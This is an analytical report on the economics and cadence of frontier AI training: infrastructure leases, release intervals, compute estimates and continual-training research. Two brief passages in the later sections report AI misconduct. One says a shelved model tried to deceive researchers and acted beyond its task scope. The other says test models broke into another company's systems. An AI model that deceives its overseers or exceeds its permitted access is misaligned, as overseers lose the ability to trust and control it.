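Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 because it rents nearly everything. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure agreements, 70 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel and must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity.

On the estimate above, the leased TPU systems cost about $22 million a day. A developer that left them idle for three months while it waited for a better training method or a bigger site would spend about $2 billion and get nothing for it. Once the lease is signed, the developer owes the rent whether or not it trains, so a run is worth doing if it is more valuable than whatever else the chips could do in that time. The only remaining reason to wait is the prospect of better algorithms, as with a cluster that the developer owns.

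New capacity also comes in small portions. The lenders release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the hardware arrives. This cautious arrangement resembles, on a small scale, the staged investment that Edelman and Ho expect across the industry. Each stage covers about $2 billion of equipment on average, which the developer can immediately use for serving customers, experiments or post-training.

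It is less clear whether the developer would use the chips for pretraining. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and in the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. If that ratio held for additional customers, each dollar's worth of chips diverted to a training run would cost the company several dollars in lost sales. The ratio cannot hold for very many more customers, since Anthropic still gave most of its compute to research. But when customers are waiting, a developer with a fixed bill has reason to serve them first, so the bill favours frequent pretraining only when there is capacity to spare. Even then, the developer may let others use that capacity, as SpaceX does. Fixed costs are therefore a good argument for constant use of the hardware and frequent releases, but a weaker one for frequent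 new generations.

Some parts of the bill are fixed for longer than others. Anthropic's chip leases run for five years, long enough to cover several generations of models, and some of its power and building contracts run for 20. It says its strategy is to secure data centre space early and put off the larger spending on chips, and it buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub. It can therefore still choose how many chips to put into buildings it has already promised to pay for.

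### The case for a squeeze

Anthropic's suppliers carry much of the risk in its present arrangements. Broadcom guarantees 87 per cent of the chip loan. Financing 20 gigawatts in the same way would take up to $690 billion of debt, with about $600 billion of guarantees. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, which together is far less than the guarantees needed. A fall in demand for AI would also hurt the guarantors when they were most likely to have to pay. Broadcom, for example, would lose chip sales just as its customers stopped paying their leases and the hardware it would have to sell lost value.

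Lenders seem to see the risk. They wanted 8.5 per cent to lend against Anthropic's own promise, and 7.75 per cent at Lake Mariner even with Google's support. Epoch AI thinks the Lake Mariner rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on what Google has promised.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, Kahn reports, against the $441 billion of infrastructure contracts it cannot cancel. Its five-year TPU leases through Broadcom total about $161 billion, or $32 billion a year, and the SpaceX deals could add up to $34 billion a year. If both ran at full size at the same time, they would cost about as much as Anthropic's entire revenue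 at its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic can sustain this only if it keeps growing, and it expects its growth rate to decline. You and Bye note that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, but only threefold in 2024, and that the boom in coding agents that began in late 2025 may fade in the same way. They also take seriously the possibility that each new level of ability opens up a new market, which could keep growth high for years. For now, growth of 47 per cent in a quarter still amounts to a 4.6-fold rise over a year, ahead of the 3.5-fold growth in the cost of runs.

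If revenue did fall behind, a developer would probably cut back on much larger runs first. It cannot return chips it has leased, so it would keep using them for customers, experiments and updates to its current base model. The easiest spending to cut would be on chips it has not yet ordered, which a much larger run needs. Because Anthropic orders 12 to 18 months ahead, a revenue shortfall in 2027 would make its next generation late or smaller than planned in 2028 or 2029.

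## What the record of model launches shows

Release dates are the most complete public record of how AI companies work, because launches are public while the cost of a training run can be kept secret. However, the conclusion one draws from them depends heavily on which launches one counts.

### How often developers release models

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists the release dates of 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It covers the period from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 16 July 2026. Segreto counted models launched on the same day as one release. The average interval between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026.

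Much of that fall reflects the growing number of competing companies. Segreto therefore measured Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and found that each had roughly halved its interval in 2025 and shortened it again in 2026. Google's interval widened in 2026.

A broader count gives much shorter intervals. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, takes its dates from the public Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker. The tracker lists 223 language models from ten developers since 2018, including the smaller and cheaper versions that Segreto mostly left out.

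| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language models, ten developers (Keenable) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Flagships, seven developers (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Flagships, Anthropic alone (Segreto) | | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Flagships, OpenAI alone (Segreto) | | 103 | 52 | 35 |

A stricter count gives longer intervals between releases. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) excludes point releases to avoid rewarding companies for inflating version numbers. It finds 13 major models from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI between early 2023 and June 2026. In the last year of that period, Anthropic released six, or one every 61 days, and OpenAI released five, or one every 73 days. These intervals are about twice as long as Segreto's. Both companies still sped up on this count, while Meta and DeepSeek did not.

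None of these lists is complete. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both state that Meta released no frontier model after it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released two months earlier.

The acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI shows up under every rule, so it is probably real. Segreto attributes part of it to the companies shipping improvements as they were ready instead of saving them for a yearly flagship, a change they can make only once. That would shorten the interval between releases even if the companies trained new base models no more often than before.

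### How long the best model stays on top

The most widely quoted figure for how long a model keeps its lead comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 tests into one scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI measured the days between each model that set a new record and the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The 17 models that led between then and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

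In this count, any increase in the top score is a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by about 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If a new leader had to beat the last one counted by at least two points, GPT-4 would have led for 14 months, until GPT-4o, on Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. The median lead after GPT-4's would be about 14 weeks instead of seven.

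Past scores also change, because Epoch AI fits all the models and tests together and refits them as results come in. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the version behind the seven-week figure, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points. On the September scores, its lead had already lasted 84 days, the longest since o1's.

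Results differ on other rankings. Keenable used a different index and averaged the time between new leaders over the last five changes. This average was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 by July 2026, so the leader has recently been changing less often. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the top model stays in first place for about 35 days on average, according to Aigazine. Most leaders drop out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten after about seven.

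For a developer that has to recover the cost of a run, falling further down the rankings probably matters more than losing first place, because few customers change supplier over a one-point difference on an index. Customers are more likely to leave a model that has dropped out of the top five. The six-month commercial life in the payback calculation therefore looks realistic, though rankings don't measure sales.

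### When developers trained new base models

Developers announce every release but seldom say which base model it uses. The table lists the new base models at four companies since GPT-4, as far as outsiders can tell. "Confirmed" means the developer has described the model as newly pretrained, "reported" means the information comes from the press or leaks, and "inferred" means outsiders have deduced it from price, speed, size or performance. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except the last one for OpenAI, which is a rough calculation explained below.

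| Developer | Model | Released | New base | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Confirmed | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Reported | – |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Confirmed | 6.4 × 10^25, or up to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Inferred, weakly | – |
| | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Reported | – |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Confirmed | About 8 × 10^26 |
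| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Inferred | – |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Inferred | 3.3 × 10^25 for its successor, 3.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Inferred | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Inferred | – |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Confirmed | – |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Confirmed | Less than Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| | Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | Inferred | – |
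| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Confirmed | – |
| xAI | Grok-1 | November 2023 | Confirmed | – |
| | Grok-2 | August 2024 | Inferred | – |
| | Grok 3 | February 2025 | Confirmed | 4.6 × 10^26 |

Two well-known models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, are missing because they probably reused an older base. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by less than 10 per cent, which suggests that xAI spent the extra compute on post-training. The evidence on GPT-5 is less clear. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), a Chinese news article that relies heavily on leaks, reports that OpenAI built everything from o1 to GPT-5.5 on a base from the time of GPT-4o. That is probably wrong about GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that it was the model code-named Spud, which the press said in March 2026 had just finished pretraining. The report may still be right about GPT-5.

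Not every row is a new generation. Google said that Gemini 1.5 Pro needed less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.5 used more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's clearest generations are these:

| From | To | Gap | Step in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 33 months | 68 times |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 23 months | 3 to 16 times |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 18 months | 2 to 12 times |

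The steps in compute after GPT-4 are wide ranges because estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of five, but both the steps and the gaps between releases have become smaller since GPT-3. If GPT-5.5 used more compute than GPT-4.5, the last gap splits into one of 14 months and another of four. So far, OpenAI has not released larger models less often. Three intervals at one company are thin evidence, but nothing in the other companies' records contradicts them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with about 4.5 times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Fable 5 followed a year later. At xAI, nine months separated Grok-1 from Grok-2, and six months separated Grok-2 from Grok 3. The company has since released Grok 4, 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6, and public estimates show no sign that any of them has a much larger base.

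Developers that publish their models' weights are easier to follow. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V4 Pro 16 months later, in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute roughly tripled between the two, from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little over twofold a year. Compute for frontier runs as a whole grew fivefold a year.

Epoch AI's tables show OpenAI launching models on 15 separate dates between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and at most three of those launches introduced a new base model. Since 2024 the company has cut the interval between its flagship releases from 103 days to 35, while its model generations have stayed one and a half to two years apart.

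Models also launch months after they are trained. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 on 8 August 2022, seven months before its release. Artificial Analysis lists April 2026 as the training data cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Anthropic decided in February 2026 to use its Mythos model internally, but didn't release Fable 5, which probably has the same base, until June. Counting to the February date, Anthropic's gap after Opus 4 was nine months instead of twelve.

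### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has usually increased training compute 100-fold between whole-number GPT versions, which would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out five months earlier and was probably itself an attempt at a "GPT-5".

The main reason was that developers had found in late 2024 that tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at about a hundredth of the cost. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate of a tenfold saving rests on limited data, and the saving varies from test to test. It applies only to the final training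 run, and OpenAI's spending on experiments was rising.

That explains how a smaller model could do better, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 too. A model of that size would have needed its own experiments, good post-training data takes time to design and collect, and OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been ahead at writing code, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" for OpenAI. Epoch AI also considers the cost of serving a large model, but gives it less weight because OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to imitate the large one.

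Chips were also scarce. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. You calls that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve customers and run experiments. By You's account, OpenAI could have made GPT-5 much larger by waiting about another year, but it preferred to release a better model sooner.

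OpenAI passed over a large run because a cheaper method gave more for each dollar and because the hardware was already in use; the price per run mattered little. If either condition changed, large pretraining runs would make sense again.

### What happened with GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could expand post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would double the run's total compute, and growth would have to slow to the pace at which developers add chips. OpenAI was also adding hardware much faster than it was enlarging its runs, so it would have capacity to spare. Epoch AI thought a shortage of good pretraining data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prove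 the prediction wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to 吕 (2026), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, described it as the company's largest training project and said it was the first for which the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 chips, at the Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports the same number from the head of Nvidia, which made the chips. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure.

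The chip count allows a rough one. One of the Blackwell chips that OpenAI used has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, then

100,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10^26 FLOP

before any post-training. That would be about 12 times GPT-5, and between 2.4 and 12 times GPT-4.5, depending on which estimate of GPT-4.5 is right. A run of 116 days would have reached 10^27 FLOP, a size that You did not expect before 2027.

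Astra was still a small step by the standard of earlier whole-number versions. It used perhaps 37 times the compute of GPT-4 and came 42 months later, a growth rate of about 2.8-fold a year. At the frontier trend of fivefold growth a year, the increase would have been more than 250-fold. 凤凰网 reported a rumour that Astra has about 10 trillion weights, more than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The next step may also be modest. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online, which would allow a run four times as large in the same time, or larger with faster chips.

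### Whether ability jumps when a new base appears

If new base models brought sudden gains, record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index should jump each time one appeared. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The lines rise by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year for reasoning models from September 2024 on. The table compares some record-setting models with the reasoning line on their release dates.

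| Model | Main change | Score | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Reasoning training | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | More post-training, smaller model than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | New base | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Update | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | New base | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
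| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | New base | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

Models with new bases do not depart much from the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro deviates the most among them, by the equivalent of about six weeks of ordinary progress. All 13 record-setting reasoning models fall within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next such model. This is a weak test on its own, because Epoch AI fitted the trend and the interval to those same models.

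The two largest gains in the series, and its only abrupt change, came from a new post-training method, which a developer can introduce between generations of base models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 added another 6.0 in December, when OpenAI was probably still using the GPT-4o base. No new base model since then has raised the record by more than 3.2 points.

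The industry's record rises more evenly than any one company's because rivals launch at different times. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Fable 5 twelve days later, and Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher, about four months of progress at the frontier. But Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, had scored 5.0 points higher than its predecessor, apparently without a new base model. GPT-4.5 scored 8 points above OpenAI's latest version of GPT-4o, more than a year's progress for models without reasoning training. Six weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model, which scored within 0.1 points of GPT-4.5.

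The frontier has risen smoothly partly because developers have increased compute in modest steps. By Ho and colleagues' formula, four times as much compute adds about 0.23 points on their scale, or roughly 5 points on the present index. The frontier gains that much in four or five months anyway. A 100-fold increase would add about 17 points at once, which would be hard to miss, but no developer has made one since GPT-4.

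GPT-6 Astra is a better test than any model in the table, but Epoch AI's data stop two days before its release. The trend value for the release date is 165.3, and the top of the band is 170.8. A score above that would be the first clear jump from a new base. The benchmarks may hide such a jump, because no model can show a large lead on a test it has nearly completed. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. The gain was moderate on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use with more room to improve. Astra scored 72.6 per cent, against 65.7 for OpenAI's previous best model, and took 47 per cent less time per task.

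### Gaps that cost does not explain

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. People had expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, in November.

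OpenAI had already spent the money for GPT-6.1 when it cancelled the model, so the cost of training cannot have caused the gap. The version number suggests that GPT-6.1 was an update to Astra's base model, in which case cancelling it delayed a release but not a new generation of models. A developer could shelve a new base model for the same reason, and that delay would be much longer and more expensive.

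GPT-6 Astra had also come out later than it could have. In August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Yicai, the Chinese business news outlet that published 吕's article, reported the same month that OpenAI had suspended frontier training for two weeks because its safety systems had fallen behind. Unlike a delayed launch, a pause in training delays all the work that follows it.

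For the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the obstacle is access to chips. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so they did not have to import any. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely.

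Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart each time. Semafor reports that it had to combine capacity from several cloud companies while developing K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the planned K4 would be larger and need more Nvidia chips, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. The larger model would come after a longer gap, as the argument about rising costs predicts, but export controls would be the cause. This forecast is weaker evidence than the launch dates, because the sources are anonymous and Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the controls.

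### Models that never reach the public

Every list in this section leaves out models that developers trained but did not release. In July 2026, an OpenAI model and what OpenAI called a "more capable pre-release model" broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. The second model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to MacRumors (2026). Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times the compute of GPT-4, but never released it. 凤凰网 mentions another OpenAI pretraining run, code-named Garlic, which it describes as a trial for a larger model called Doug. The public knows about Astra only because OpenAI had come close to launching it.

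Such omissions all make the time between base models look longer, and the increase in size look larger, than they really were. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 14 months apart. If it pretrained and discarded an intermediate-size base halfway between them, it was training a new base every seven months.

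## Updating a model continuously instead of starting again

Developers keep improving their current model between new base models. If they could do this indefinitely, they would not have to discard a $10 billion run and start again. The longest well-documented attempt to keep training one network through constant changes is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 system.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019, when the system beat the world champions. During those ten months the team kept changing the network, the rewards and the information the network received, and the game's publisher released new versions. A change came about every two weeks, far too often to train a new network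 each time, so the engineers altered the existing network and continued training it. They did this more than twenty times and called it surgery.

The rule of surgery is that the altered network must play exactly as the old one did before training resumes:

π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

where π(o) is the set of probabilities that the network gives to its possible actions. To widen a layer, for example, an engineer can give the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The larger network then produces the same answers as before, and training gradually moves the zeros. Where an exact match was impossible, the team accepted an approximate one.

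After the championship match, OpenAI trained a second copy from scratch with the final design and called it Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Duration | 10 months, with 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98 per cent of games against OpenAI Five |

Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level. The paper dates Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is under four weeks, but elsewhere gives its length as two months. The compute figures do not depend on the dates.

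The comparison makes starting fresh look better than it was, because nobody could have trained Rerun without the ten months of work that produced its design. The team estimated that restarting after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months. If each restart had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been about four times the compute of OpenAI Five. Surgery therefore saved time and compute while the team was looking for a good design, even though a fresh run was more efficient once they had one. OpenAI Five had only 159 million weights and learned a single game, so the five-to-one ratio is weak evidence about language models.

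### More reinforcement learning on the same base

Developers usually update a language model with more reinforcement learning, which saves the entire cost of pretraining it again. The network's size and design stay the same, and the model learns few new facts because it trains mainly on its own attempts at problems.

Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure this by the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts:

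pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. A base model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning that raises p to 90 per cent makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already find the answer.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested this first on a small image classifier, whose pretraining they could control. They pretrained it on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common classes reduced the range of images that the network could classify within k attempts. Reinforcement learning on the rare classes widened that range at first, but the network then began to forget the common ones. The range did not shrink in a network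 that started from random weights.

Their language models behaved similarly. After reinforcement learning, a model often stayed so close to its base that a linear approximation around the base's weights reproduced it well. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but after long training on them it could no longer solve some of the easy ones.

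The coding software company Cursor found no such trade-off. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose average score and best score over several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. This may be compatible with the findings of Nguyen and colleagues, who expect real gains where the base model is weak and has little to forget. Long tasks in a working codebase may be such a case. However, Cursor measured these scores on its own test set, for a product it sells.

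In another experiment, Cursor gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned more reward. If that holds at larger scale, a better base model makes every later round of post-training more productive, and a developer that only post-trains gives up that benefit.

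### Further pretraining on new data

A developer can also resume pretraining on new text, as DeepSeek did for V3.1. The main danger is forgetting, in which new data overwrites what the model learned from the old. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data with the new.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared continuous updating with restarting. They divided a large web archive into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained a model with 3 billion weights on them in order. The model got 110 billion tokens from the first month and a much smaller, fixed number from each later month. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the data available by its cutoff. The errors in the table are relative to the last of those seven models, and lower is better.

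| | New data only | Half replay, falling learning rate | Seven fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 440 billion | 440 billion | 1,160 billion |
| Error on past months | 0.082 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Error on the current month | −0.011 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Score on fixed general tests | 49.6 | 49.3 | 50.6 |

A single model updated continually with replay, which mixes old data in with the new, used 2.6 times less compute than a series of models trained from scratch. It nearly matched the series on old data. It beat the series on current data because each model in the series was up to two years out of date before the next one replaced it.

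How much continual training saves depends on how often the developer would otherwise restart. The last of the seven models was trained on about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually updated one, and still had the best score on the general tests. Continual training is worthwhile for a developer that needs an up-to-date model every month, but starting again is cheaper for one that wants the best possible model once.

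Starting on old data also seems to have a lasting effect. When Li and colleagues took the model pretrained on May 2013 data and trained it on all the later months at once, it scored 49.9, slightly below the fresh model's 50.6. No single mixture of old and new data suited every subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, an old programming library, but hurt with PyTorch, a newer one, because it gave too much weight to pages written before PyTorch existed.

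Forgetting was also manageable in other experiments. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained Llama-type models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. Both replay and gradient alignment, which favours updates that help with old and new data together, kept learning stable without forgetting. Continuing to train an existing model can also work far better than training a new one on too little data. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), a small model trained first mainly on English and then on Portuguese scored 27.1 on a Portuguese test suite, while a model of the same design trained from scratch on 120 billion Portuguese tokens scored 11.7. The comparison does not hold compute equal, because the first model had already received a great deal of training.

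### Why trained networks become harder to teach

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn, even if it forgets nothing. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they had fitted it, then continued on the whole dataset. They compared these "warm-started" networks with others trained on the whole dataset from random weights. On one standard set of images, an 18-layer network reached 74.4 per cent accuracy after a warm start and 78.0 per cent when trained from random weights. On a harder set the figures were 35.0 and 41.4 per cent, and on an easy one there was almost no difference. Both kinds of network fitted their training data equally well, so the warm start harmed only performance on new images.

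Ash and Adams could close the gap by changing the training settings, but the warm-started networks then took as long to train as fresh ones. A simpler remedy worked better. Before each new round, they shrank every weight towards zero and added a little random noise:

new weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

This kept most of what the network had learned, and much of the time saved, while letting new data change it more easily.

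The damage can build up over many rounds. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch at each stage, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at every step removed the loss entirely.

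These were small networks that saw the same images many times, whereas a language model sees most of its text only a few times. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, therefore tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. Each model studied eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers taught a copy of the model Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually became slower to learn, and larger ones held out for longer. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began followed

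T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights this gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion about 9 trillion. Three of the smaller models also declined when they studied all eight languages together, so sudden changes of subject were not the only cause.

The same formula puts the onset at about 10 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights, and Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion. The onset would come later for frontier models. For a sparse model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are used for any one token, it would come somewhere between 32 trillion and 560 trillion tokens, depending on whether active or total weights matter. These estimates extrapolate the formula at least a hundredfold beyond the models it was derived from. The measured decline was also small, at a few per cent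 or less in the larger models.

Long pretraining can also make a model harder to train further. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes post-training saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse after post-training than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive, so that any given change did more harm. The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. For the largest models, then, loss of plasticity looks manageable and probably forces few restarts today.

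### Adding chips, enlarging the network and distilling

A developer that receives new chips during a run can save the model's weights, restart the job on the larger cluster and process more data at each step. Epoch AI thinks this is possible with engineering effort. The developer then doesn't have to wait for the complete cluster, but training does not always speed up in proportion to the added chips. In an early phase of Dota 2 training, Berner and colleagues found that a model processing eight times as much data per step reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast, and so used about three times the compute. They expected this inefficiency to shrink later in training, when the problem became harder.

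More chips do nothing to enlarge the model. An influential rule from 2022 recommends about 20 training tokens for each weight. Since a token costs about six operations per weight, a model with W weights should get

C = 6 × W × 20W = 120W²

of compute, and 25 times more compute calls for a model five times as large. Developers often ignore the rule in order to have small models that are cheap to run. Llama 3's smaller version had nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. A base model can therefore absorb far more compute than the rule suggests, but with shrinking returns and, in small models, the loss that Springer and colleagues describe.

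Surgery could let a developer get past a model's fixed size by widening the trained model and continuing from there, which would preserve the pretraining already done. But it could not easily undo early choices that have shaped all the weights, and OpenAI Five's lower ceiling suggests that this could limit performance. No developer has publicly said that it made a frontier language model this way.

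Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns faster if it copies the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. Cursor used distillation to speed up Composer 2, training an add-on to predict the main model's exact output. Distillation saves much of the cost of training the student and most of the cost of serving customers, but someone must first pay to train the teacher. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models also trained better when they started with weights selected from a large one.

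### What developers say they do

Cursor discloses more than most companies about how it updates its models. To build Composer 2, it took Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open base model, pretrained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 uses the same base and recipe.

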